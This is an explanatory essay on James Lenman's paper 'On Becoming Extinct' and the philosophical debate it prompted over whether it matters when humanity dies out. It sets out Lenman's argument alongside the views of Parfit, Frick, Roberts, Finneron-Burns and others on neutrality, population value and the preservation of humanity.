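# James Lenman's "On Becoming Extinct" and whether the timing of human extinction matters

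## What Lenman asked, and what he set aside

James Lenman published "On Becoming Extinct", a paper in moral philosophy, in the *Pacific Philosophical Quarterly* in 2002. Humanity will end one day, and Lenman asked whether it would be better for that to happen later rather than sooner. He argued that, for someone looking at human history as a whole, the date does not matter, though people living at a particular time can still have good reasons to want others to come after them.

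Lenman is a professor of philosophy at the University of Sheffield and taught earlier at Lancaster and Glasgow. He is a critic of consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its results are. His staff page, the University of Sheffield's *Jimmy Lenman*, also lists work on contractualism, which holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. David Benatar later reprinted the paper in his anthology *Life, Death, and Meaning*. The Salem State University library's contents list for the third edition places it between John Leslie's "Why not let life become extinct?" and Benatar's own "Why it is better never to come into existence", and Lenman's view also falls roughly between theirs.

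### An end that will come anyway

Lenman took it as certain that humanity will die out sooner or later. "The Second Law of Thermodynamics will get us in the end", he wrote (quoted in Baek 2018, *How to Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory*), and he thought it fantastically unlikely that nothing else would get us first. The law implies that the energy available for life runs down over time. In *A good exit*, a paper about how our species should end, Handfield describes the stages. In around five billion years the Sun will swell into a red giant and engulf the Earth, which will have become too hot to live on millions of years earlier. Moving to another star would only delay extinction, since the stars will eventually go out. Handfield knows of no rival hypothesis about the fate of the universe on which our species could last forever.

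The argument uses this physics only to establish which outcomes we should compare. Handfield explains the comparison through the death of an individual. A death harms someone when she would otherwise have gone on to enjoy enough further good, so to judge a particular death we have to ask what would have happened instead. For a species, the alternative to extinction in 2100 is extinction at some later date, so we are always comparing two finite histories.

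The certainty of human extinction leads Lenman to ask whether its timing matters, but it does not show that earlier and later extinction are equally good. Everyone dies, yet it is usually worse to die at twenty than at eighty. Lenman therefore needs further premises to answer his question.

The word "extinction" is also somewhat ambiguous. Torres (2025) points out in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that many people use it for the disappearance of *Homo sapiens*, while some futurists count any successors we might have as part of humanity, even nonbiological ones. On the wider usage, our species could disappear without human extinction. Handfield avoids the problem by assuming that no other species will carry on our culture, so our species and our culture end together. The simplest reading of Lenman's question likewise assumes that nobody remains after extinction to continue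 anything human beings began.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Suppose a war or an engineered plague kills all eight billion people within a week. Now suppose instead that everyone alive freely decides not to have children. They live long, contented lives, look after one another, and die of old age, the last of them about a century from now.

Both stories end with no human beings, but they differ in how humanity gets there. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) calls the process "Going Extinct" and the condition that follows it "Being Extinct", and compares them to dying and being dead. A person can dread a painful death without dreading nonexistence, or dread both.

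The childless generation is an idealisation. A real last generation would run short of nurses and farmers, and many of its members might despair. But the case is less far-fetched than it looks in one respect, because, as Torres notes, the decision need not be unanimous. A birth rate that stays below replacement level would eventually have the same result. Imagining extinction without the killing and the pain lets us ask whether anything bad remains. Philosophers have disagreed sharply about this. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Jan Narveson, a more recent utilitarian, sees nothing bad in people voluntarily having no children, even if humanity dies out as a result, and concludes that we have no obligation to keep humanity going.

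Lenman's question belongs here. It concerns being extinct, and whether it is worse for that condition to begin sooner.

Some reasons to avoid an extinction event are easy to mistake for reasons to keep humanity going. Handfield gives the example of runaway climate change, in which the oceans acidify, harvests fail, and famine leads to war and disease until nobody is left. That would be a dreadful time to be alive, and we have reason to spare people from it. But giving the same people gentler lives would fully satisfy that reason, whether or not anyone came after them. Handfield makes the same point about the last human being. A longer life might be good for her, and it would also prolong the existence of the species. But we would have just as much reason to prolong her life if she had a million neighbours, so that reason doesn't depend on her being the last.

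Handfield's test seems right, and we need it because in practice saving lives and postponing extinction nearly always happen together. Anyone who prevents an all-out nuclear war saves billions of lives and also postpones the end of humanity, so we can infer very little from our horror at such a war about which of these effects we are responding to.

Lenman's thesis is compatible with what Torres calls the "consensus view", that extinction would be bad at least insofar as it causes suffering or involuntary early death. Torres reports that even most people who favour extinction accept this view. A catastrophe that killed everyone would cut short eight billion lives and cause great fear and grief. These would be terrible harms to the people concerned, and causing them on purpose would be a monstrous wrong. Someone who agrees with Lenman therefore keeps every ordinary reason to prevent such a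 catastrophe. When they take the wide view, they give up one additional reason, that it would bring forward the end of human history.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns makes a similar distinction from a contractualist position in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017). She considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from coming into existence, mean the loss of rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. She is asking whether extinction is wrong, whereas the first half of Lenman's thesis is about whether one outcome is worse than another, so neither conclusion entails the other. But both still count the harms to people who actually exist.

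### Perspectives and populations

Much of the debate depends on the perspective one takes. From the *impersonal perspective*, one views all of human history at once, from no particular time and with no special concern for any person or generation. This is like reading two complete histories of humanity, one ending in the year 2300 and the other in the year 12,300, and asking which is better without belonging to either.

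This reader cares how things go for the people in the chronicles, but cares about all of them equally. As Handfield observes, even an impartial observer with minimal benevolence would want people's projects to flourish.

The *generation-centred perspective* is the view of people living at a particular time, with their own attachments, projects and hopes for successors. A botanist forty years into a century-long study of a forest has a reason to want there to be botanists sixty years from now. That reason depends on when she lives and what she is working on, and someone living in the year 9000 would not share it.

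Two further terms concern how the number of people bears on the value of an outcome. On the *total view*, an outcome is better the greater the sum of well-being in it. If *n* people exist and their lifetime levels of well-being are *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on up to *w*ₙ, the value of the outcome is

*V* = *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ.

If a hundred people are each at level 10, the total is 1,000. Adding fifty more at level 8, without affecting the first hundred, raises the total to 1,400. The second outcome is better, even though nobody in the first group gains anything. An extra life that is bad on balance has a negative *w* and makes things worse.

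*Neutrality about extra lives* is the view that adding people with good lives makes the world neither better nor worse in itself. On this view, the fifty newcomers do not in themselves improve the world. Nor does a couple make the world worse by deciding against a third child who would have had a good life. A believer in neutrality can still count the effects an extra person has on others, since a third child might be a joy to her sisters or might one day cure a disease.

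If the next ten thousand years would contain mostly good lives, and nothing else changes, then on the total view history is better for including them, whereas given neutrality the extra lives alone do not make it better. In an abstract posted by Queen's University, Owen Clifton describes the utilitarian case for postponing extinction, which rests on the greatest net sum of happiness, as the dominant one. He also reports the common objection that we have reason to make people happy but no reason to create happy people.

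### Parfit's comparison

The best-known statement of the opinion that Lenman opposes comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit asked his readers to compare three outcomes:

1. peace;
2. a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity;
3. a nuclear war that kills everyone.

A war with survivors is worse than peace, and a war that kills everyone is worse still. Torres reports that most people think the difference between peace and the war with survivors is the greater one, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater.

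With today's population, the first step, from peace to a war that kills 99% of people, would kill about 7.9 billion. The second step, from 99% to everyone, would kill another 80 million. If only deaths counted, the first step would be ninety-nine times as bad as the second, so Parfit's verdict has to depend on the people who would have lived later. Survivors of the smaller war could rebuild and have descendants, while the larger war would leave no one to do so. Torres cites an estimate by the astronomer Carl Sagan that 500 trillion people could live on Earth if humanity lasted another ten million years, which is more than sixty thousand times the number alive now.

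Torres also illustrates the disagreement with a graph of a catastrophe's badness against the number of people it kills. Both sides can draw the same rising line up to the last death. There the line levels off for those who locate all the badness in the process of going extinct, but it shoots upward for Parfit, because the last death is when the whole future is lost.

Parfit's example is about war, but it also compares an earlier extinction with a later one, because the survivors' descendants will die out too, in a thousand years or a billion. Lenman's thesis therefore applies to it directly. From the impersonal perspective, someone who agrees with Lenman will count the last 80 million deaths as an enormous evil, but will not count the early end of human history as a further and much larger loss.

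Even setting aside Lenman's objections, Parfit's verdict depends on three assumptions. The survivors must recover, which is not guaranteed. The lives that follow must be good on the whole. Parfit was later rather cautious about this, writing in 2011 that our descendants "might" make the future very good, and Mogensen remarks in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that "might" falls well short of "will". Finally, the absence of those lives, or of something only they could bring about, must count as a loss. The total view is the simplest way to support this last assumption, but there are others. Some people would most regret the projects humanity left unfinished, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe.

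### The thesis in two parts

Lenman argues that, from the impersonal perspective, it does not matter whether humanity ends sooner or later, setting aside how much suffering and early death the ending involves. From the generation-centred perspective, it can matter a great deal, because people living at a given time may have attachments and projects that give them good reason to want successors. Both claims concern being extinct rather than the harm of dying in a catastrophe, and the second applies equally to a generation that has no children and dies peacefully.

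Trisel (2004), who finds the argument convincing, reports its first part without qualification in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, as the claim that the timing does not matter impersonally. Lenman's own wording may be more guarded. He accepted that the last generation suffers a misfortune, but some generation has to be the last, and "from an impersonal standpoint, it makes no very obvious difference" when the misfortune falls. This is a weaker claim than that the timing makes no difference, and it leaves those who think the timing matters to show what the difference is.

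Lenman's two claims about extinction are consistent. Suppose, by analogy, that two children are drowning, equally far from shore, and there is time to save only one. A stranger may see no reason to prefer one rescue to the other. The father of one of them has a very good reason to save his own child, and he need not believe that the world will be better for it. A summary that gives only Lenman's first claim makes him sound indifferent to whether anyone comes after us. Handfield, who uses both claims, credits Lenman with the best proposal he knows of for explaining why the prospect of imminent extinction dismays us.

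## Why a later end might not be better, viewed impersonally

Lenman supports the first half of his thesis by elimination. He looks for something that would make a longer human history better as a whole, and finds nothing convincing. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every possible history of humanity comes to an end, so the alternative to an early end is a later one.
2. It does not matter in itself how many people there ever are.
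3. Human history has no natural narrative shape that an early end would spoil.
4. Some generation must be the last. Delay changes who bears that misfortune, but somebody bears it in every history.
5. Nothing else makes a later end better, viewed impersonally.

If all five premises are true, the date of extinction makes no difference from the impersonal perspective. The fifth is the least secure, because someone may always think of another candidate. This may explain Lenman's guarded wording. Cholbi, in a critique of the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, attributes to Lenman the firmer view that we can think extinction bad only from a generation-centred perspective.

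### The number of people

Three invented histories, in which every life is equally good, show how much depends on the second premise. The figures are only illustrative.

| History | Good lives per century | Duration | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion | 10 centuries | 100 billion |
| B | 1 billion | 100 centuries | 100 billion |
| C | 10 billion | 100 centuries | 1,000 billion |

The total view ranks A and B equal, although B ends 9,000 years later, and ranks C above both. B and C end at the same time, so the date can't explain why C ranks above B. People who hold the total view want a later end only because a longer history usually has more people in it. In *Unfinished Business*, a paper on what humanity would leave incomplete, Knutzen (2023) points out that the same reasoning could favour a universe with one enormous generation over one with a trillion generations.

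Handfield compares a similar pair of populations. One is about the size of New York's and dies out fairly quickly, while the other is the size of Swindon's and lasts far longer. Each life in the first has an equally good counterpart in the second, and he sees no reason to prefer either history. He finds some appeal in the idea that a long life like Haydn's is better than a short one like Mozart's, even if both contain the same amount of good, but he can't find the same appeal in a long-lived species. Someone who prefers B to A thinks longevity itself is good, and Handfield admits it is hard to argue about this without begging the question.

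Most of the dispute concerns A and C. Suppose that C's first ten centuries are exactly like A's. C then has everything good in A, plus another 900 billion good lives. Someone who accepts neutrality about extra lives can say that these additional lives don't make C better.

### For and against neutrality

Roberts (2025) defends a version of neutrality in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, using an example much like that of the couple who decide against a third child. Most people would probably agree with her that the world is no worse for lacking a happy child she never had.

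Johann Frick, who thinks humanity is worth preserving for its own sake, gives a more practical reason, which he takes from John Broome. When a safer road saves someone's life, it also makes possible all the descendants that person later has. Their combined well-being will usually be much greater than the survivor's, yet we ignore it when we decide what the road is worth. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that perhaps we ignore it only because we know so little about those lives. They add that we do count future people when we assess genetic screening to prevent disabilities. Their point about ignorance is good, but the screening example isn't much of a problem for neutrality, because a person can be neutral about whether someone exists and still care how well she lives.

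Neutrality also avoids what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. The total view ranks two thousand billion people at well-being level 1, whose lives are barely worth living, above ten billion people at level 100, because the first population has a total well-being of 2,000 billion and the second only 1,000 billion. Clifton, in *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?*, reports the related objection that a dystopia might contain more net happiness than a utopia, but failing to postpone extinction seems terrible only if it deprives us of the utopia.

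The simplest form of neutrality can't be right. A couple might be able to have no third child, a third child at level 5, or the same child at level 8. If adding her is neutral in both cases, then each outcome is exactly as good as not having her, which makes the two equally good. But level 8 is better for her and worse for nobody. Broome used this kind of argument against neutrality, and Roberts accepts it. She restricts neutrality to cases where no available alternative would have been better for the added people. On her view, having the child at level 5 when level 8 was possible makes the world worse than not having her. Restricted neutrality can still rank A and C equal, but only if C's extra people could not have had better lives. Real histories would rarely meet such a strict condition, though Roberts allows that looser versions are possible.

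Roberts is answering Jeff McMahan, who considers extinction "the worst of all practically possible events". McMahan uses a case from Jonathan Glover, in which a pill would give everyone now alive the best life they could have but make them all infertile. If taking it makes things worse, as McMahan believes, the explanation must have something to do with the people who would otherwise have lived, because everyone now alive gains.

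Roberts agrees that merely possible people matter for their own sakes and that existence can benefit someone, but she doubts that every loss counts. According to what she calls the loss distinction thesis, a person's loss counts against an outcome only if that person exists at some time in that outcome. The people missing from A lose something by not living in C, but they never exist in A, so their loss doesn't make A worse.

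McMahan objects that nearly everyone thinks it bad to create a child whose life would be miserable, so by the same reasoning a happy child's prospects should count in favour of creating her. Roberts answers that the miserable child exists in the outcome where she suffers, whereas the happy child never exists in the outcome where she misses out. This makes Roberts's position consistent, though it won't persuade anyone who sees no reason why the difference should matter. But she claims only that McMahan's explanation is incomplete until he rules out her thesis.

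McMahan's other case is harder for neutrality. We could populate a distant planet, where most people would have good lives and far fewer would have terrible ones. If only the misery counts, it seems we must leave the planet empty. Roberts thinks we may populate it because each possible inhabitant has a good chance of a good life, just as a parent may take a promising gamble for a child. But she accepts that the populated world is worse than the empty one.

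Lenman needs the timing of extinction to make no difference. But any realistic version of C would have some miserable people among the extra 900 billion. If we count their misery but not the others' happiness, C is worse than A, and it would be better for humanity to end sooner. Beard and Kaczmarek raise the same problem for Frick. Lenman could say that good lives can cancel out bad ones without ever making a history better, but he would then have to explain why good lives count only until they have cancelled out the bad ones.

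Rejecting neutrality raises problems too, as McMahan admits in a passage that Roberts quotes. If we have only a weak reason to create happy people, our reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many believe. If we have a strong reason to create them, we have a duty to have children far more often than most people would accept.

Da Silva (2015), in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, describes a compromise, Parfit's two-tier view, on which outcomes that are worse for particular people count for more but missing good lives still count for something. Even a small weight would matter here, because if each missing life counted for a hundredth as much as an existing one, the 900 billion missing from A would count for as much as 9 billion existing lives. Roberts objects that creating twenty happy children wouldn't make up for mistreating one existing child, and that defenders of the view tend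 not to say what number would. Still, the compromise shows that Lenman's second premise requires extra good lives to add nothing at all, not just that existing people matter more than possible ones.

### Complaints and compensation

Finneron-Burns gives a contractualist argument for discounting the unborn. If we act on a principle that permits us not to create a certain person, she never exists, so she has no burden to complain of. Finneron-Burns adds that existence is something a person needs in order to have interests, not an interest itself.

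Beard and Kaczmarek reply with an idea from Parfit's final paper. Existence can be good for someone without being better for her than never existing, and people have an interest in receiving benefits as well as in avoiding burdens. A person who would be glad to be alive might therefore have grounds to reject a principle that permits us not to create her. Finneron-Burns worries that such claims to existence could, depending on their weight, make every action wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that these claims can be real and still weigh less than the claims of people who exist anyway.

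They concede that their arguments couldn't force a contractualist to change her mind. In any case, the exchange gives Lenman less support than one might expect, because T. M. Scanlon, whose contractualism Finneron-Burns follows, does not allow impersonal values as grounds for rejecting a principle. So even if the unborn have no complaint, a longer history might still be impersonally better.

Da Silva accepts that missing lives count, but argues that benefits to existing people could outweigh their loss. In his main example, an intergalactic salesman offers a pill that raises everyone alive to the highest possible level of flourishing but leaves them infertile. If that level is high enough, taking the pill produces a better history than refusing it, even if refusing would give humanity millions more years.

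The level would have to be very high. Suppose that every life in the three histories is at level 10, and that the 10 billion people in A's last century cause the early end by taking the pill. To make up for the 900 billion missing lives, or 9,000 billion units of well-being, each of them would have to go from level 10 to level 910. Da Silva concedes that human beings as they are probably couldn't gain enough to offset the loss of millions of years, and imagines a pill that takes us beyond our present limits. He thinks his cases support Lenman. They show that an early end need not be worse all things considered, but they don't support the second premise, because if the pill's benefits have to make up for the missing lives, then without those benefits the later end would have been better.

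### The shape of history

We can say that someone who dies at twenty has died young because human lives have a usual length and a familiar course. Lenman denies that human history has either. In a passage that Handfield quotes, he writes that if humanity lasts for countless millennia, "today will seem to have been the childhood of our species", and that if we disappear tomorrow, today will seem to have been its old age. These labels depend on when the end comes, so we can't use them to show that it came too soon.

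Lenman allows that history would have a shape if it had a goal that it might be tragic not to reach, but he thinks few people now believe it has one. Kant came close to this view when he suggested that nature might need an immense series of generations to develop human reason fully. On such a view, an early end would interrupt history before it reached its goal.

Jonathan Bennett wrote in 1978 that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", partly because people had begun long-term endeavours and not yet finished them. He regarded this hope for humanity's future as a personal preference, although his talk of a story makes it sound like the view that Lenman rejects. He also saw no reason to create people for the sake of their happiness. Knutzen tries to turn Bennett's preference into an argument that others might accept.

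The argument depends on a distinction between perpetuation-value and progress-value. Art may be worth carrying on, but people could never finish it, whereas science has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, that people can get closer to. Knutzen argues that if this goal is worth reaching, we have some reason to hope that humanity lasts long enough to make further progress, whoever does the work and even if it makes nobody happier.

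This does not require the shape that Lenman denies, because people gave themselves the task of understanding physics. Knutzen accepts that this reason to avoid extinction would not exist if people had never taken on such projects, and that it would disappear once they had completed them. But it is still impersonal and compatible with neutrality. It might even favour B over A, since the same number of people spread over a longer period could have more time for discovery. The third premise can therefore be true while the fifth is false.

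Lenman could answer that a finished science matters only to people who care about it, which returns us to the generation-centred perspective. Knutzen considers a similar worry, that it would be pointless for people to form a pattern of lights that nobody ever saw and that did nothing for those taking part. Knutzen replies that science has a valuable goal and that people find meaning in contributing to it. That is true, but then some of the appeal comes from what science means to the participants, and Knutzen leaves open how much weight the rest has.

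Handfield is more doubtful. He finds it odd to value the duration of progress, since it would hardly be worth giving up some discoveries to spread the rest over a longer period. He takes more seriously the idea that humanity's highest achievement matters, and admits he can't refute it. But that idea would give us no reason to continue once we had reached a permanent plateau. It might even favour stopping before a decline, as Thomas Hurka suggests that Muhammad Ali's career would have been better without his last fights.

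Lenman also considers diversity. Da Silva reports that Lenman thinks it matters more that humanity exists at some point in history than that it continues indefinitely. Handfield notes that if the concern is biodiversity, Lenman can reply that other species might do better without us.

### The last generation

To test the fourth premise, Lenman imagines a Book of Fate, in a passage that Da Silva quotes. We learn from the book that a catastrophe will one day wipe us out and that many millions of people will die in terror and pain, but we don't learn when. Should we care how soon it happens? The suffering comes whatever the date, and a later date means that other people go through it instead of us.

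Even without a catastrophe, the last generation loses something, because nobody will carry on its projects. Handfield agrees that some generation must bear this loss, but argues there is always a reason to delay it. His model divides a generation's well-being into private goods, which it produces and enjoys itself, and shared goods, which it gains when later generations take part in its projects. Suppose each generation has 8 units of private goods, plus 2 units of shared goods if another generation follows. In a history of ten generations, the first nine have 10 units each and the last has 8. If an eleventh generation follows, the tenth rises to 10 and the eleventh has 8. The tenth generation gains and nobody loses, since the eleventh would not otherwise have existed.

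Lenman could describe the same histories differently. Each has one generation at 8, and the longer history has an extra generation at 10, which, given neutrality, doesn't make it better. Both descriptions are accurate, and the choice between them depends on whether an impersonal observer may keep track of which people gain. Handfield's view seems stronger here, because an impartial observer who wants people's projects to flourish can be glad that the tenth generation's projects continue. So delaying extinction might still have some value even if adding lives does not.

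Handfield expects conditions will eventually become so grim that any further generation would have wretched lives. The people alive then might still want successors to continue their projects, but from an impartial point of view it would be better if humanity ended.

### Lenman's case against utilitarianism

The sceptical argument fits Lenman's wider criticism of utilitarianism. In *Should We Maximize Utility?* (2025), Lenman and Bramble take opposite sides on whether we should try to maximise welfare impartially. Lenman argues that trying to improve the whole universe on a cosmic time scale leads to "imperious moral overreach". He also argues that utilitarianism leaves us clueless, because it makes right and wrong depend on things we can never hope to know.

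"On Becoming Extinct" argues that if extra lives add no value, a utilitarian cannot justify prolonging human history solely by the number of people it would contain. Cluelessness is a separate objection. If we can't know how the distant future will go, we can't be confident that a later end would be better, but we also can't conclude that the timing makes no difference.

Ben Bramble defends utilitarianism as a claim about what we have most reason to do. In one chapter of his half of the book, he discusses whether utilitarians should accept the total view or a person-affecting view, on which an outcome's value depends on how it affects particular people. A utilitarian who accepts the person-affecting view could agree with Lenman about extra lives and still think it better to delay extinction for the sake of the generation that would otherwise be last.

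## Whether humanity is worth preserving for its own sake

Johann Frick agrees with Lenman that extra happy lives do not in themselves make a history better. But in *On the survival of humanity* (2017), he argues that the value of humanity itself gives us a moral reason to keep it going. If Frick is right, Lenman may have missed a way in which a later extinction could be better.

### The argument from additional lives

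Frick begins with the argument he wants to replace, which he calls the Argument from Additional Lives. On this argument, an extra happy life makes the world better, other things being equal, and there will be more happy lives if humanity lasts longer. Since we have a moral reason to make the world better, we have a moral reason to make humanity last. "Happy" here means worth living, and "other things being equal" sets aside effects such as the suffering that more human beings might cause to animals.

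Frick rejects the first step. He thinks the value of well-being is conditional on somebody's existing. If there is going to be a person, it is better for her life to go well, but the well-being she would have is no reason for there to be such a person. He compares two outcomes, using Ω for someone who never exists:

*P* = (5, 3, Ω) and *Q* = (5, Ω, 5).

*Q* is better because it does better by the people who exist in it, even though the second and third people are different individuals. When populations differ in size, Frick thinks adding someone often produces an outcome that is neither better nor worse than the original, nor exactly as good. He calls two such outcomes "on a par", a term he borrows from the philosopher Ruth Chang.

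Parity solves the puzzle about the third child. Having her at level 8 is better than having her at level 5, so the two can't both be exactly as good as not having her, but they can both be on a par with it.

But parity runs into another of Broome's objections, that neutrality is "greedy". Here is a small example:

*R* = (5, Ω), *S* = (5, 2), *T* = (4, 4).

If adding the second person at level 2 is neutral, *R* is not better than *S*. *T* is better than *S*, because the same two people have more well-being in total and share it more equally. If *R* were better than *T*, it would also be better than *S*, which contradicts the first claim. So *R* is not better than *T*, even though the first person is worse off in *T* and adding the second person should not have made up for that loss.

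Frick accepts neutrality anyway, and denies that it has to be free of "greed". He claims only that adding lives is neutral often enough to undermine the Argument from Additional Lives, not that all populations of different sizes are on a par.

### Cherishing something and keeping it

Frick's own argument has four steps.

1. Humanity has *final value*, which means that it is valuable for its own sake and not only as a means to something else. Its value comes from its unusual capacities, including language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science and a sense of history.
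2. We often respond properly to a thing's final value by cherishing, respecting and protecting it, and none of this requires us to want more things of the same kind.
3. When a thing can last for a long time with adequate care, as persons, species and languages can, responding properly to its value includes caring whether it survives.
4. We therefore have a moral reason to ensure that humanity survives.

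Frick's view gives us a reason to prevent extinction without giving us a reason to maximize the population. In the invented histories, it gives him a reason to prefer B to A, because humanity lasts longer in B with the same number of lives. He does not say how strong this reason is or exactly what it is a reason to do.

Mogensen compares this with the conservatism of the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who favoured keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with better ones. Mogensen finds the approach intuitive but sees two problems with it. One is that neutrality is greedy, meaning that neutral lives can swallow up a gain as well as a loss. A longer history contains more of something valuable, humanity, but also billions of extra lives that are supposedly neutral, so it may turn out to be merely on a par with the shorter one. Frick could answer that he claims only that we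 have a moral reason to preserve humanity, not that the longer history is better overall. But Lenman's thesis is about which history is better, so this answer does not refute it.

The other problem is whether humanity deserves to be cherished. Cohen wanted to conserve things that are valuable on the whole, not just in some respect, and human beings are capable of great evil as well as great art. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust it "would not be a special tragedy if humankind ended". Mogensen adds that anyone who wants to conserve valuable species, as a conservative would, has a reason to regard humanity as a threat, because human activity has driven extinction rates among mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians at least as high as those of the five great mass extinctions.

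### Good to have existed, or good to last?

If humanity has final value, a universe in which we exist at some time contains something valuable that an empty universe lacks. It doesn't follow that another thousand centuries of humanity would make the universe even better. Lenman could therefore grant Frick's first step and still deny that the date of extinction matters.

A language is a good test of whether it is better for something valuable to last longer. Its last speakers have reason to teach it to their children, and an outsider who admires its poetry may hope they succeed. Suppose that people speak the language for 1,000 years in one complete history of the world and for 3,000 years in another. If we leave out any additional poems and any grief at the language's disappearance, which matter for other reasons, it is hard to say what makes the second history better. The same seems true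 of a species of rhinoceros that lasts for three million years instead of two, although some people may feel that the longer-lived species has added more.

If duration itself improved a history, it should make no difference whether we added the extra time at the beginning or the end. Suppose human beings had appeared 10,000 years earlier and were going to die out on the same date. Hardly anyone who hopes humanity will survive regrets that this didn't happen. They care about something that already exists and that we could lose. Frick describes this concern well, but it isn't a preference for longer histories as such.

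Frick's best reply is that valuing a thing includes wanting it to continue. Someone who didn't mind whether a language died out next week would not really cherish it. This seems right, at least for things that can last. Christine Korsgaard pointed out to Frick that we savour a concert without trying to preserve it. Humanity is brief compared with the stars, but it can last for a long time if people look after it, so it is more like a language than a concert.

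This reply stays within the impersonal perspective, because Frick's reason for preserving humanity doesn't depend on the attachments that define the generation-centred perspective. Mogensen considers a version of conservatism on which people have reason to conserve only what exists in their own time. Cohen rejected that version and treated present and future things alike. He also distinguished valuing a thing because of its relationship to oneself from valuing it for what it is. Frick's reason rests on valuing humanity for what it is. A visitor from another planet, with no human friends and no stake in our projects, could recognise that value and want humanity to survive.

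It does seem to depend on a point in time, though. The visitor arrives while there are still human beings to protect, whereas a reader comparing two finished chronicles has nothing to protect. To prefer the longer chronicle, the reader needs the further premise that a history is better when the valuable things in it last longer. Mogensen notes, correctly, that nothing in principle prevents us from ranking possible worlds in this way. But an account of how to treat valuable things does not provide that ranking, and Handfield found no appeal in it when he compared his two populations. We could therefore have Frick's moral reason to prevent extinction while, as Lenman holds, the date makes no difference from the impersonal perspective.

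### What has to survive

Towards the end of his paper, Frick imagines human beings continuing as a series of separate generations, each starting from scratch and unaware that the previous one existed. The species survives, he writes, but "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost". Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’* (2024), suggests that what is lost includes people's connections with past and future generations and their knowledge of what those generations did. The species could last a million years in this condition, so how long *Homo sapiens* exists cannot be what matters to Frick.

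Finneron-Burns gives three further cases in which the species survives but humanity arguably does not. In one, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and reproduce but can never rebuild the population. In another, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason, and with it art, science and complex language. In the third, every human life is wretched. People who worry about extinction would probably find little comfort in human beings surviving in any of these ways.

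Finneron-Burns also finds an ambiguity in Frick's claim that cherishing a thing doesn't commit us to wanting more instances of it. The thing could be human beings or humanity, and there can hardly be more than one humanity. If he means human beings, we could value them without creating more, and so let the species die out. Frick has told her that he doesn't intend this. If he means humanity, we still have to create people to keep it going. We can preserve the Great Sphinx of Giza without building another, but she thinks humanity is more like a forest, whose trees die and need replacing.

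The forest comparison suits Frick's view rather well. A forester can replace dead trees for the sake of the forest without needing to make it bigger. Similarly, Frick can say that we have a reason to create some people, provided the reason is that humanity would continue and not that those people would be happy. He can't say exactly how many people make up humanity, but the number of trees that make a forest is also vague.

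Humanity might not have to consist of human beings. Frick bases its value on capacities that other beings might also have. Finneron-Burns imagines that people have transferred their minds to computers, or that conscious machines have replaced us, and that these successors do science, make art and flourish. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, who both write about existential risk, would count such beings as part of humanity. Derek Shiller argues that we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for artificial minds with better lives.

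Finneron-Burns disagrees with all three. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, so on her account humanity would end even if machines took over everything we do. She explains why the bodies matter by using Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. From the first point of view, it may not matter who does the science, but we feel a kinship with our own kind. This kinship is reasonable to care about, but it is much closer to the generation-centred perspective than to the impersonal one, so it supports Lenman more than Frick.

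### Weighing humanity against its members' lives

Anyone who thinks humanity's survival has value of its own has to say how that value compares with the value of people's lives. Fanciullo (2024) argues in *Why prevent human extinction?* that no one can do this convincingly. He groups Frick with others who hold "additional value views", on which humanity's continuation is valuable beyond the welfare of future people. He prefers the "welfare aggregation view", which is in effect the total view applied to humanity's future.

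A future might contain 1,000 billion people, each with a life either just worth living (level 1) or just not worth living (level −1). Both views rank this future above extinction if everyone is at level 1, and Fanciullo expects both to rank it below extinction if everyone is at level −1. Frick says that his reason "would presumably be outweighed or cancelled" if our more immediate descendants' lives were not worth living.

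Suppose everyone starts at well-being level 1 and we lower the lives to −1 one at a time. On the total view, the future stops being better than extinction at the midpoint, when good and bad lives balance. Lowering one more life brings the total to −2. If the future is then no better than extinction, humanity's additional value seems trivial, since it made a difference only at the exact midpoint. If the future is still better, it must stop being better at some later point, which depends on how much weight we give to humanity's survival. If survival is worth 100 units of well-being, that point comes 50 lives past the midpoint, and if it is worth a billion units, 500 million lives past it. Fanciullo sees no principled way to choose the weight.

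Lenman considers whether the two outcomes might be imprecisely equal, as one might say of Einstein's genius and Bach's. This is much like parity, and it doesn't remove the problem, because the future must still become worse than extinction at some later point, and we would have to say where.

The difficulty is real, but it arises whenever we weigh different kinds of value. Nobody can say exactly how much pain would outweigh the worth of a great symphony, yet it doesn't follow that only one of them matters. Fanciullo concedes that he hasn't shown additional value views to be false, since there may be a correct weight that we don't know. The total view gives simple answers only because it counts every extra happy life as an improvement, which Frick and Lenman both deny.

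Fanciullo has since narrowed his criticism. In *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), he distinguishes outright value views from conditional ones, and finds that many conditional views avoid the recent attacks entirely but still face another challenge. On one conditional view, humanity's survival might be worth a billion units if total well-being is not negative, and nothing otherwise. That value would not be trivial, because it would affect how much people now alive should sacrifice to prevent extinction. But the view has the odd consequence that, if total well-being were exactly zero, making one life slightly worse would wipe out a billion units of value.

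Clifton criticises the related proposal that postponing extinction matters because it keeps rational activity going. He argues that this proposal faces objections similar to those against utilitarianism, but stronger. One adapts the familiar complaint about creating happy people: "we have reason to make people rational, not to make rational people". Frick can avoid this objection because he wants to preserve humanity rather than multiply rational beings.

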